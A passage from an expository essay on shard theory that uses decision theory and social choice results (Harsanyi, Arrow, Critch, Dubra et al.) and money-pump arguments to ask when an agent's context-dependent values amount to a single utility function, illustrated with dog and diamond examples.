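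### When the ratios are constant

Suppose each shard cares about outcomes, and let vᵢ(o) be the value of outcome o to shard i. The shard's bid for an action is the value it can expect from it:

bᵢ(a, c) = E[vᵢ(o) | a, c]

Here E means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are if it takes action a in context c. Since a sum of averages is the average of the sum, the score becomes

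S(a, c) = E[Σᵢ gᵢ(c) · vᵢ(o) | a, c]

In any one context, then, the agent ranks actions by the expected value of a single function, namely the shards' values added together with the activation strengths as weights. To see when the function is the same in every context, suppose that the ratios between activation strengths never change. We can then write gᵢ(c) = k(c) · wᵢ, where the weights wᵢ are fixed and k(c) is a positive number for how active the shards are overall. This gives

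S(a, c) = k(c) · E[u(o) | a, c], where u(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ(o)

Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the agent ranks actions by expected u in every context. u is a fixed function over outcomes, as required by the view that the agent has a single utility function.

The context still affects how reliably the agent takes the action it ranks highest. Suppose the dog-shard is always four times as active as the diamond-shard. With strengths of 1 and 0.25, the agent looks for dogs with probability 0.82. Doubling both strengths raises the probability to 0.95, and halving them lowers it to 0.68. Looking for diamonds never becomes more likely than looking for dogs, however much the strengths vary at this ratio. An agent can therefore have many context-dependent shards and still have one utility function, with some noise in its choices.

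If the ratios vary, the weights in the sum vary too, and the agent's preference between some pair of gambles will reverse, even if its preference between a dog and a diamond does not. For example, suppose the dog-shard's activation strength is 1 in both the park and the garden, while the diamond-shard's is 0.25 in the park and 0.5 in the garden. A dog is worth 2 to the dog-shard and a diamond is worth 2 to the diamond-shard, so the agent ranks a dog above a diamond in both places. Suppose it must then choose between a certain diamond and a 40 per cent chance of a dog. The gamble scores 0.8 in both places, but the diamond scores 0.5 in the park and 1 in the garden. The agent therefore prefers the gamble in the park and the diamond in the garden, and no single u(o) fits both preferences.

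Duplicate shards are an exception. If two shards value only dogs, activation can move from one to the other without affecting any choice. More generally, changing the ratios between activations always changes some choice between lotteries, unless some shard's values are a weighted combination of the other shards' values, plus a constant.

The derivation also works only if shards respond to expected outcomes. A subshard that makes a baby reach for any visible pouch does so whether or not the pouch is empty, so it has no vᵢ to put into the sum. The derivation also assumes the weighted sum, whereas the theorems on combining values are meant to show when such a sum is the only acceptable rule.

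### Different shards, same behaviour

In the gated sum, activation strengths and bids appear only as products. If we double a shard's activation strength and halve its bids, every score stays the same. More generally, for any positive number λᵢ(c),

[λᵢ(c) · gᵢ(c)] · [bᵢ(a, c) / λᵢ(c)] = gᵢ(c) · bᵢ(a, c)

So we can't work out how active a shard is just by watching what the agent does.

In the park, the diamond-shard has an activation strength of 0.25 and bids 2 for looking for diamonds. We could equally say that it is fully active, with a strength of 1, and bids 0.5. If we redescribe the dog-shard in the office in the same way, both shards are fully active in both places, and the agent still looks for dogs with probability 0.82 in the park and 0.18 in the office. The smaller bids could reflect the agent's beliefs, if it thinks that a search for diamonds in the park would succeed one time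 in four. On this description, the agent's values never change, and it has a single utility function.

The two probabilities also do not show that the agent values dogs or diamonds at all. It might just have two habits, one that is active only in the park and bids 1.5 for looking for dogs, and one that is active only in the office and bids 1.5 for looking for diamonds. These habits would give the same probabilities, 0.82 and 0.18.

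An experimenter could rule out some of these explanations by letting the agent choose between a guaranteed dog and a guaranteed diamond. If it still tends to take the dog in the park and the diamond in the office, neither its beliefs about where to find them nor a fixed u(o) can explain the pattern. The experimenter could also offer many lotteries in each context to work out the combined values the agent acts on there.

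Even then, more than one set of shards would fit. The combined values might come from a dog-shard and a diamond-shard whose strengths change from place to place. They might also come from a park-shard that values dogs four times as much as diamonds and an office-shard with the opposite values, each active only in its own place. With enough contexts, the experimenter could find the smallest number of shards that explains the choices, but could not identify them.

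*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* describes two ways a proposed set of shards could fail. There might be no consistent function from contexts to bids that accurately predicts the agent's behaviour, or there might be one that hardly compresses the observations, for example because it just lists the agent's move in every situation. These tests are sensible and would reject many bad proposals, but they can't distinguish the dog-shard from the park-shard, because the two descriptions make the same predictions and are about equally short.

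The definition of a shard offers a way to resolve this, since it refers to past reinforcement as well as present influence. If reward for finding dogs in many different places strengthened the same computations, that is evidence for a dog-shard rather than a park-shard. A researcher could make this precise by recording how each reward changes a network's parameters and grouping similar changes together, with each group defining a shard. This requires a lot of storage for a large network, because each recorded change contains as many numbers as the network has parameters. Other researchers look for shards in the internal activity of trained networks.

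### Steering away from a rival's context

In the model so far, shards bid only on what to do in the present context. Their bids can also affect which contexts the agent enters, so one shard can keep another inactive. For example, a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle can keep a shard that values sweets from activating.

Suppose the agent is in the office and about to go out. One route takes it into the park. The other follows a street where the activation strengths are the same as in the office. Wherever it ends up, it will look for dogs or diamonds with the probabilities already given for that context. Let c_r be the context that route r leads to. A shard that looks ahead can bid on the route according to what the agent would do there:

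bᵢ(r, office) = Σ P(a | c_r) · bᵢ(a, c_r)

The probabilities in this formula come from the agent's whole future policy, including the influence of the other shards.

For the diamond-shard, the park is worth only 0.18 × 2 = 0.36, because the dog-shard will be strong there. The street is worth 0.82 × 2 = 1.64. The dog-shard's bids are the reverse, but in the office its activation strength is only 0.25. The scores are

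street: 1 × 1.64 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 1.73

park: 1 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 1.64 = 0.77

The agent takes the street with probability 0.72. If the park route were shorter, and this added 0.5 to that route's score, the agent would still take the street with probability 0.61, so it would usually accept a longer walk to avoid a place where it would want something else.

A diamond-shard made only of reflexes couldn't do this, because the agent's world model has to represent what the agent would do in the park, and the shard has to respond to that prediction. The doughnut framework leaves open whether shards can access one another's plans or commit to a course of action, which experiments would have to settle. People evidently can commit, but a small trained network may be too limited to do so.

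An agent may avoid a place even if its values wouldn't change there. If the ratios between activation strengths are constant, the agent ranks dogs and diamonds the same way everywhere, but it may choose more carelessly where k(c) is low, which gives it a reason to avoid those places. Similarly, someone who puts off a decision until morning may have the same values when tired as when rested. To show that the ratios vary, we would need to find that the agent avoids places where it would reliably prefer the option it now ranks lower.

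### Other ways to model context

The gated sum describes a neural network with fairly separate subnetworks, each implementing a behaviour that reward has strengthened. A subnetwork becomes more active when the current situation resembles those in which it led to reward, and a softmax or similar function selects among the behaviours. This is one machine-learning interpretation of shard theory. Alternatively, circuits for different interpretations of the situation might compete, and once one interpretation was selected, such as "this is a place for dogs", the rest of the network would produce only one candidate action. Or the network might have no separate subnetworks, and every reward would slightly adjust the whole network. All three kinds of network could produce the same probabilities in the park and the office.

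Under this interpretation, shards might also form coalitions when activity in one subnetwork feeds into another, so that the two become active together. The gated sum doesn't include this interaction, but we could add it by letting each activation strength depend on the others.

*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with similar components, built to imitate people. It represents a person's active values as ten context-dependent numbers, one for each basic human value in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. After an exhausting day at work, for example, hedonism may be strongly active and suppress self-direction. A language model proposes several actions, a separately trained verifier scores how well each one fits the context and the active values, and the agent takes the highest-scoring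 action.

Zhang and colleagues used 1.1 million records of what 15,571 people did on Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare, and held out a tenth of the people for testing. Adding the verifier to a language model already trained on such records raised its accuracy at predicting review ratings from 0.43 to 0.47. It also made the simulated population about as varied in its values as the real one. When they instead prompted an ordinary language model to reason at length about people's psychology, the variance of the simulated people's values was about 41 per cent too low.

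As in the gated sum, context activates values, and those values affect the scores of actions. But the verifier is a trained network that doesn't necessarily add up separate contributions from the ten values. The list of values is also fixed in advance, so the system can't be used to explain how a history of reward produces a particular shard. And because the test added the whole verifier at once, the improvement in accuracy may not have come from context-dependent values.

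Both the verifier and the gated sum score one decision at a time, which makes it hard to represent an agent that sticks to what it is doing. If the agent in the park chose afresh every minute, with a probability of 0.18 of turning to diamonds each time, it would on average give up on dogs at the fifth or sixth choice. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) models lasting behaviour by adding "options" to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. An option consists of a set of situations in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping. An option for playing with a dog might start when a dog is nearby, have the agent throw sticks for as long as the dog brings them back, and usually stop when the dog leaves.

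Options capture persistence, and their starting situations are a kind of context. But a situation either allows an option to start or it doesn't, so an option can't have an activation strength of 0.25. Only one option runs at a time, so two options can't jointly favour a visit to the jeweller with the dog. In the standard setting, the agent also uses its options to maximise a single reward function. Options therefore describe how an agent organises its behaviour, but not whether its values conflict.

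In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, the economists Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) considered an observer who knows what a person chooses from every possible set of options, but not the context of the choices. If no single ranking of the options explains all the choices, the observer can look for several rankings such that each choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. For example, it takes two rankings to explain a diner who chooses salmon when the menu offers salmon and steak, but steak when it also offers frog legs.

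Kalai and colleagues showed that any pattern of choices can be explained with at most one fewer ranking than there are options. One proof starts with an option that the person doesn't choose from the full set, such as frog legs. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and frog legs second. If the person chooses salmon from some menu, the ranking with salmon first explains the choice. If the person chooses frog legs, the menu must be missing some other dish, and the ranking with that dish first explains the choice, since frog legs come next.

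With three dishes, then, two rankings can explain any set of choices. Such an explanation is informative only if it needs far fewer rankings than the maximum, and the same is true of a gated sum that can use any number of shards. The model also doesn't give the rankings strengths or determine when each one applies.

The models in *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* are closer to the gated sum. A person has several utility functions and combines them in a way that depends on the set of options. A "mistake" is a case where removing options the person wouldn't have chosen changes the choice. Under an additional assumption about the scale of the utility functions, explaining a person's choices generically requires at most five utility functions per mistake. Someone whose choices are nearly consistent therefore needs only a few.

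The softmax in the gated sum also makes the ratio of two actions' probabilities depend only on the difference between their scores, so adding frog legs to the menu can't change the odds of salmon against steak unless it changes the scores. In shard theory, it can change them, because the sight or thought of frog legs is part of the diner's context. But these economic models include no context other than the menu, so they can't describe an agent that chooses differently when offered the same dog and the same diamond in two places.

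## When can several values be combined into one utility function?

An agent whose priorities change from place to place can end up with less of everything it values. Suppose an agent visits two places, A and B, equally often. In A it can get 1 dog or 3 diamonds, and in B it can get 3 dogs or 1 diamond. If the dog-shard decides in A and the diamond-shard decides in B, one visit to each place yields 1 dog and 1 diamond. Swapping the two choices would yield 3 dogs and 3 diamonds.

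An agent with a fixed exchange rate never makes this mistake. If a dog is always worth w diamonds, the agent takes the diamonds in A when w is below 3 and the dogs in B when w is above 1/3. With any rate between 1/3 and 3, it therefore gets 3 of each.

| Choice in A | Choice in B | Total | Best if a dog is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dog | 1 diamond | 1 dog, 1 diamond | (no rate) |
| 3 diamonds | 3 dogs | 3 dogs, 3 diamonds | between 1/3 and 3 diamonds |
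| 1 dog | 3 dogs | 4 dogs | more than 3 diamonds |
| 3 diamonds | 1 diamond | 4 diamonds | less than 1/3 of a diamond |

No rate w leads to 1 dog and 1 diamond, because taking the dog in A requires w to be at least 3 and taking the diamond in B requires w to be at most 1/3.

The gated-sum agent makes this mistake if A is the park and B is the office. Suppose each shard now bids the number of dogs or diamonds on offer. In the park, one dog scores 1 × 1 = 1 and three diamonds score 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the agent takes the dog. In the office, three dogs score 0.75 and one diamond scores 1, so it takes the diamond. With milder dog-to-diamond activation ratios, 2:1 in the park and 1:2 in the office, the agent would make the better choices here but still make the mistake with other offers. Given 1 dog or 1.5 diamonds in the park, and 1.5 dogs or 1 diamond in the office, it would end up with 1 of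 each instead of 1.5 of each. Whenever the ratio differs between two places, some pair of offers leads to this mistake. If the ratio is constant, the agent has a single utility function and no pair of offers does.

As with the kennel and the jeweller's, all this assumes that the dogs and diamonds are equally good in both places.

### Supporting lines

We can plot each policy as a point, with dogs on the horizontal axis and diamonds on the vertical. The four policies in the table are the corners of a parallelogram. The agent can reach the points in between, on average, by picking a policy at random at the start and keeping to it. For example, an even chance of "dogs everywhere" or "3 of each" gives an average of 3.5 dogs and 1.5 diamonds. A set of points is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Randomising makes the set of average results convex, whatever policies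 the agent started with.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy serves one value better without serving another worse. Here the Pareto-optimal policies lie on the two upper-right edges of the parallelogram, which run from 4 diamonds, through 3 of each, to 4 dogs. When the achievable results form a convex set, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

w₁ · E[v₁] + w₂ · E[v₂]

for some fixed weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and not both zero. Here v₁ and v₂ are the two values (the number of dogs and the number of diamonds) and E is the average over contexts and coin tosses. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves this for two parties who share a machine and says that his results extend to any number of parties.

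The proof starts from a Pareto-optimal point P. The points with more dogs and more diamonds than P fill a quadrant above it and to its right, and the agent can't reach any of them. The quadrant and the achievable set are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line through P separates them. This is called a supporting line, because it touches the achievable set at P and has the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives the exchange rate between dogs and diamonds. All points on the line have the same weighted sum, and only points beyond it have a higher one, so no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than P. Neither weight can be negative, because the quadrant extends without limit upwards and to the right, and a negative weight would put part of it on the same side of the line as the achievable set.

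At the corner where the agent gets 3 of each, there is a supporting line for every exchange rate from 1/3 to 3 diamonds per dog. At the point with 3.5 dogs and 1.5 diamonds, the only supporting line runs along the edge, where a dog is worth exactly 3 diamonds. Every policy on that edge ties for the highest weighted sum, so the weights alone don't determine which of them an agent that maximises the sum will choose.

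Conversely, if both weights are positive, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. This can fail if one weight is zero. An agent that gives diamonds no weight might leave one on the ground even though it could pick it up without losing any dogs. Critch avoids this exception with a weaker definition, under which a policy is Pareto-optimal unless another is better for both parties.

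### The role of coin tosses

If an agent can't randomise, some reasonable compromises between its shards don't maximise any weighted sum. Suppose the only available policies yield 4 dogs, 4 diamonds, or 1.5 of each. Without randomising, the compromise is Pareto-optimal, because neither extreme is better for both shards. But it beats 4 dogs only if a dog is worth less than 0.6 diamonds, and beats 4 diamonds only if a dog is worth more than about 1.67 diamonds, so no exchange rate makes it the best option. If the agent can toss a coin between the extremes, it can average 2 dogs and 2 diamonds, and the compromise is no longer Pareto-optimal.

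But a coin toss between 4 dogs and 4 diamonds always leaves one shard with nothing. It is better than the compromise only if each shard prefers a 50% chance of 4 to a guaranteed 1.5. If each shard's utility is the square root of the number it gets, the coin toss gives each shard an expected utility of 1, while the compromise gives it about 1.22. The plot's axes should therefore show each shard's expected utility, not the number of dogs or diamonds. On those axes, the compromise maximises the equally weighted sum of the shards' expected utilities.

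An agent that faces the same choice many times often doesn't need a coin, because it can divide its visits between policies. For example, suppose it makes nine visits to A and one to B. If it takes dogs in A and diamonds in B, it gets 9 dogs and 1 diamond. If it swapped every choice, it would get 3 dogs and 27 diamonds, which is worse for the dog-shard. But if it took diamonds on only one of its visits to A, and dogs in B, it would get 11 dogs and 3 diamonds, which is better for both shards.

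### Which weights?

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but doesn't determine which to use. Taking dogs everywhere and taking diamonds everywhere are both Pareto-optimal. Critch makes the same point about two nations bargaining over a shared AI system. A policy that ignores one nation entirely is Pareto-optimal, but that nation would be unlikely to agree to it. Choosing the weights requires a further principle, such as a bargaining rule.

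We may not be able to infer the weights from the agent's behavior either. In our example, an agent that gets 3 dogs and 3 diamonds could value a dog as much as half a diamond or as much as two diamonds. The weights also have no meaning until we fix the units of each shard's utility function, since its scale is arbitrary.

The theorem also applies to only one set of available policies at a time. An agent could value a dog at 2 diamonds in one world and at half a diamond in another, and be Pareto-optimal in each. But if the agent might be in either world, the two worlds are contexts like A and B, and using different weights will make it lose something on some offers. The case for fixed weights is therefore strongest when we evaluate one policy for everything the agent might face.

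### Harsanyi's theorem

An older result fixes one set of weights for all lotteries at once. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was asking how a society should weigh the interests of its members. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three premises:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries meets the conditions of expected utility theory, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's four.
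- The overall ranking meets them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for every individual, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities represents the overall ranking:

U(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ(o)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive this by dividing fruit between two people, and their argument works equally well with shards. Suppose the dog-shard cares only about getting a dog and the diamond-shard only about getting a diamond. One lottery gives an even chance of both or nothing. Another gives an even chance of a dog alone or a diamond alone. In either lottery, each shard has a half chance of getting what it cares about, so both shards are indifferent. By the Pareto premise, the agent must be indifferent too. Since it evaluates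 lotteries by expected utility,

½U(both) + ½U(nothing) = ½U(dog) + ½U(diamond)

If we set U(nothing) to 0, then U(both) = U(dog) + U(diamond), which is why the values add. The weights come from cases that affect only one shard. If two lotteries differ only in what they offer the dog-shard, the agent must rank them as the dog-shard does, so the agent's utilities for them are the dog-shard's utilities multiplied by a constant, which is the dog-shard's weight.

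Harsanyi originally used a weaker Pareto premise, under which society is indifferent between two options if everyone in it is. This is enough for a weighted sum, but it allows zero or negative weights. An agent could then satisfy the premise while avoiding dogs that its dog-shard values.

An agent can have a utility function that isn't a weighted sum of its shards' values. For example, let U(nothing) = 0, U(dog) = 0.6, U(diamond) = 0.4 and U(both) = 0.8. This agent prefers an even chance of a dog or a diamond to an even chance of both or nothing, because the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.4. If we raise the chance of getting both to 51 per cent, each shard prefers the second lottery, since it is now more likely to get what it values. The agent still prefers the first. It therefore meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions but sometimes overrides its shards when they agree.

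### Do shards meet the premises?

The philosophical assumptions that Harsanyi's theorem needs are far from trivial for shards, although Harsanyi thought them "almost trivial", according to a remark that Mongin (1994) quotes.

The theorem requires each shard to rank lotteries. The reflex of reaching for a visible juice pouch doesn't rank a 40 per cent chance of a dog against a guaranteed diamond, or even compare two different chances of juice. Udell says that a small shard like this just runs a fixed sequence of actions when triggered, and is poorly modeled as an intelligent planner. He thinks larger shards can become sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. These are better candidates for the theorem, if they respond to probabilities roughly as expected utility theory requires.

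Even a sophisticated shard may be inactive most of the time. A dog-shard that is active only near dogs does not influence a choice between two jobs, and we have to decide whether it is indifferent between them or has no ranking. If we treat it as indifferent, the Pareto premise allows the other shards' preferences to determine the overall ranking. If it has no ranking, it fails the completeness condition.

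The requirement that the overall ranking meet the same conditions is a bigger problem, because we want to find out whether it does. Harsanyi's theorem gives the form the combined utility function must take if one exists and the agent never overrides shards that agree, but it can't show that one exists. The result about supporting lines requires only that the agent's policy be Pareto-optimal, and we can apply it even to reflexes by choosing the values ourselves. An agent that comes home with 1 dog and 1 diamond could have had more of both, however its shards work, though if they are all reflexes, none of them will detect the loss.

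Some well-known objections to Harsanyi matter less for shards than for people. Greaves mentions critics who reject the Pareto premise for lotteries because they value equality between persons, but few people think shards have a right to equal treatment. Her own article addresses the complaint that Harsanyi never showed that a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures their well-being. She argues that this is largely a dispute about the meaning of "well-being". We can set it aside here because we want to describe an agent's choices, not add up the well-being of its parts.

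### Rankings without strengths

Suppose we know only the order in which each shard ranks the options. Majority voting can then fail badly. Add a juice-shard to the other two, and let their rankings be:

| Shard | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-shard | dog | diamond | juice |
| Diamond-shard | diamond | juice | dog |
| Juice-shard | juice | dog | diamond |

The shards prefer a dog to a diamond, a diamond to juice, and juice to a dog, each by two votes to one. These preferences aren't transitive, so no utility function can represent them.

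The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. He studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. He required the overall ranking to be complete and transitive, and to respect unanimous preferences. He also required that no individual be a dictator whose preferences always prevail, and that the choice from a menu depend only on how the individuals rank the options on that menu. No rule meets all these requirements. Peitler and Schlag point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024) that Arrow also assumed, without stating it as a separate condition, that one overall ranking applies to every menu.

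Rankings leave out how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as an example from the economist Pearce shows. Four of five children prefer option x to option y, because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure, and so prefers y. Counting preferences favours x, but no sensible person would choose it. An agent that only counted how many of its shards favoured each option could similarly accept a great loss to one shard for tiny gains to four others.

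The impossibility remains even with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. With them, we can say that the fifth child's loss is large compared with other things that could happen to that child, but each child's scale still has its own units. Peitler and Schlag create common units by giving each individual's worst option a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, then add up the utilities. In one version, the best and worst options are taken from the current menu, so the overall ranking can vary from menu to menu. In the other, they are taken from all possible options, so the ranking can depend on options that aren't available.

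The two versions give different results in our example. If we rescale for each menu, the dog-shard gives the single dog in A a utility of 1, and the diamond-shard gives the 3 diamonds a utility of 1. The totals are equal, as they are in B, so the agent is indifferent in both places and might well end up with 1 dog and 1 diamond. If we rescale over everything available in either place, the single dog in A has a utility of only 1/3, because the agent could get 3 dogs in B. The agent then chooses the diamonds in A and the dogs in B, and gets 3 of each. An agent that adjusts the strength of its values to the options in front of it can therefore end up with less of everything it values, just as an agent whose shards take turns can.

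Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a utility function for an agent made of shards, because it concerns rules that have to work for every possible set of rankings. Harsanyi's theorem, by contrast, takes one set of preferences as given. The dog, diamond and juice shards could belong to an agent that prefers dogs to diamonds and diamonds to juice. Arrow's theorem matters if we want a rule that still works after learning changes the shards, or one that designers can apply to many agents.

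The strengths of preferences may also be easier to compare between an agent's shards than between members of a society. Economists have no agreed way to compare the strength of two people's preferences, but the gated sum adds all the shards' bids into the same total, so how much the dog-shard's bid counts against the diamond-shard's is a fact about how the agent works. Their relative weight may vary with context, however.

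### Options that an agent doesn't rank

Two shards in conflict might also leave the agent with no preference either way. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. To represent them, we can use a set of utility functions in place of one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed when this works. If an agent's preferences meet the other three conditions, with a slightly stronger version of continuity, there is a set of utility functions 𝒰 such that

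p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in 𝒰

Here p and q are lotteries, and E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. The result also requires a technical assumption about the set of outcomes, which holds whenever the set is finite.

Suppose the set contains every exchange rate at which a dog is worth between half a diamond and two diamonds. The agent then has no preference between one dog and one diamond, because the diamond is better at the lowest rate and the dog is better at the highest. Slightly improving one option doesn't create a preference. The agent still has no preference between one dog and 1.1 diamonds, whereas an agent that was exactly indifferent between a dog and a diamond would prefer the 1.1 diamonds.

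This agent can still make some choices without settling on an exchange rate. It prefers 3 dogs and 3 diamonds to each of the other three results in our first table, because that result ranks higher at every rate between 1/2 and 2. If the set included every rate, however high or low, the agent would still prefer 3 of each to 1 of each but would have no preference between 3 of each and 4 dogs. Its preferences would then match the Pareto ranking. One reason Dubra and colleagues give for studying incomplete preferences is that a decision maker may be composed of several agents with different aims.

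Their theory also implies a limit on what we can learn about shards from an agent's preferences. Two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences if every function in either set is a weighted sum of functions in the other, with nonnegative weights, plus a constant. Suppose an agent prefers one lottery to another only when a dog-shard and a diamond-shard both approve. Requiring the approval of a hundred more shards, each with its own mixture of the two values, wouldn't change its preferences, because those shards approve whenever the first two do.

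Dubra and colleagues show that for any incomplete ranking, there is a single utility function that agrees with it on every pair it ranks. In the example with rates from 1/2 to 2, we could use a rate of 1. Maximising this function never selects an option that the agent ranks below another available one. But we can't recover the original preferences from the function, because it also ranks pairs that the agent doesn't. An agent with incomplete preferences might keep whatever it already has when offered an unranked alternative, and a single rate doesn't predict that.

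*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) explains that Danan, Gajdos and Tallon proved a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for this case in 2015. Under the Pareto condition, each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each individual's set. Suppose the dog-shard has two utility functions because it doesn't rank puppies against grown dogs. Each of the agent's utility functions must then combine one of these two with one of the diamond-shard's. The agent can still leave out some combinations, so it could always favour puppies. The 2026 paper rules this out with a further Pareto condition, which brings every combination into the agent's set.

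### Shards with different beliefs

So far the shards have all used the same probabilities. Economists call this case "risk", as in roulette, and use "uncertainty" for cases like horse races, where each person has their own probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that Harsanyi's theorems don't extend well from risk to uncertainty. Mongin showed in the 1990s that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, society generally can't both respect all their unanimous preferences and maximise expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

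Critch worked out what a Pareto-optimal policy looks like in this case, where each party judges the policy by its own beliefs. The agent still maximises a weighted sum, but the weights shift as it makes observations. After an observation o,

new w₁ / new w₂ = (old w₁ / old w₂) × P₁(o) / P₂(o)

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the two parties gave to the observation, taking the agent's own actions into account. If they start with equal weights, and one party gave the observation a probability of 0.8 while the other gave it 0.2, the weights become 4 to 1. After another observation with the same two probabilities they are 16 to 1. The party that predicts better has more and more say over what the agent pursues.

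Critch compares this to settling a bet. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. Both therefore prefer a policy that gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it and only 20 from sharing. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy, because the colour of the cake makes no difference to how much anyone enjoys it. Critch shows that any policy with fixed weights is worse for at least one of them.

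When their beliefs differ, both shards can prefer the policy that looked like a mistake in this section's first example. Suppose the dog-shard assigns a probability of 0.8 to the next visit being to A, and the diamond-shard assigns 0.8 to it being to B. If the agent takes the dog in A and the diamond in B, the dog-shard expects 0.8 dogs and the diamond-shard expects 0.8 diamonds. If the agent swaps its choices, each shard expects only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so both prefer the first policy. If the shards start with equal weights, arriving in A makes the dog-shard's weight four times the diamond-shard's, and arriving in B does the opposite. The gated-sum agent has the same ratios in the park and the office.

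So activation strengths that vary with context can be Pareto-optimal by the shards' own beliefs. But if A and B are in fact equally likely, the agent will average half a dog and half a diamond per visit, when it could have averaged 1.5 of each. The shards agree on the policy only because at least one is wrong about where the agent is going. Greaves reports a related objection by Mongin and d'Aspremont to applying the Pareto principle to uncertain prospects. They argue that people's beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference as their tastes.

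In a technical sense, Critch's agent still maximises one expected utility. He imagines a weighted coin toss that decides at the outset which party's beliefs and utility function are correct. The agent's policy is optimal given its uncertainty about the result. But the utility function depends on how this imaginary coin landed. No utility function of dogs and diamonds alone would produce the same policy, because the rate at which the agent trades one for the other changes with what it sees.

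This applies to shards only if they can have separate beliefs. Pope and Turner deny that each shard has its own world model, while Udell treats it as a matter of degree. If all the shards use the same circuits to detect features of the world, they share a single world model. A shard with detectors that no other shard uses has its own way of dividing up the world, which affects behaviour only when that shard is active. If the shards share a world model, the probabilities in Critch's formula are always equal, so the weights stay constant. Critch's paper and a later version of it, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), both recover Harsanyi's weighted sum in this case.

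An agent could also make decisions using one set of beliefs, whatever its shards predict. Mongin and Pivato discuss this kind of approach for societies. The society follows people's unanimous preferences about final outcomes, but not their unanimous preferences about gambles when those preferences rest on conflicting beliefs. In our example, such an agent would give A and B equal probability, apply a fixed exchange rate and end up with 3 of each, even though both shards expected to do better with the other option.

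## Do the costs of inconsistent choice push an agent towards one utility function?

The gated-sum agent can lose even more if it trades with someone who knows its activation strengths. Suppose it always chooses the option with the highest score. In the park, a dog is worth four diamonds to the agent, so it will give a trader three diamonds for one dog. In the office, a diamond is worth four dogs, so it will give the trader one dog for a third of a diamond. If it arrives in the park with nine diamonds, it leaves with three dogs, and after a visit to the office it has one diamond. The trader has the three dogs back and eight more diamonds than before.

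This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it with less than it started with. The trader has to meet the agent first in the park and then in the office, so it helps to control where the agent goes. The trader has to repeat the round to take almost everything from a richer agent. An agent that starts with 81 diamonds has 9 after one round and 1 after two. The trader also has to buy and sell at very different prices. If a dog cost one diamond everywhere, the agent would buy nine dogs in the park, sell them for nine diamonds in the office and lose nothing.

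The pump also works only if the agent doesn't foresee the second trade. In the park, its nine diamonds score 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. If it knows that it will soon trade any dogs it buys for a single diamond, buying them scores only 0.25, so it keeps its diamonds.

But foresight exposes the agent to a different scheme. Suppose it is in the park with three dogs, and the trader plans to offer it one diamond for all three once it is in the office. The agent can predict that it will accept, because in the office the diamond will score 1 and the three dogs 0.75 in total. In the park, it would much rather keep the dogs. If the trader offers to stay away in return for two of them, the agent hands them over, since in the park the remaining dog scores 1 and the diamond only 0.25. It ends up with one dog, although it could have kept all three by refusing the offer in the office.

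An agent with a fixed exchange rate avoids both losses. It would trade 3 diamonds for a dog only if a dog was worth at least that much to it, and then it wouldn't trade the dog away for a third of a diamond.

### From sure losses to axioms

Many writers on AI safety have concluded from cases like these that sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as if they were maximising expected utility. Elliott Thornley (EJT) sets out their argument before attacking it in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The first premise is that, according to certain theorems, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another in some respect it cares about and better in none. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose such strategies.

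In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions from losses of this kind. His main premise is that it is irrational to pay for something you could have kept for free, if you know in advance what offers you will get. He begins with someone who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. A dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor has the original contract and $60 less.

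This professor treats each choice as if it were the last, and *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to that assumption. Gustafsson agrees that the dean's scheme fails against someone with foresight. He replaces it with one in which the victim predicts the later trades and pays at the start to avoid them, much as our agent pays the trader to stay away from the office.

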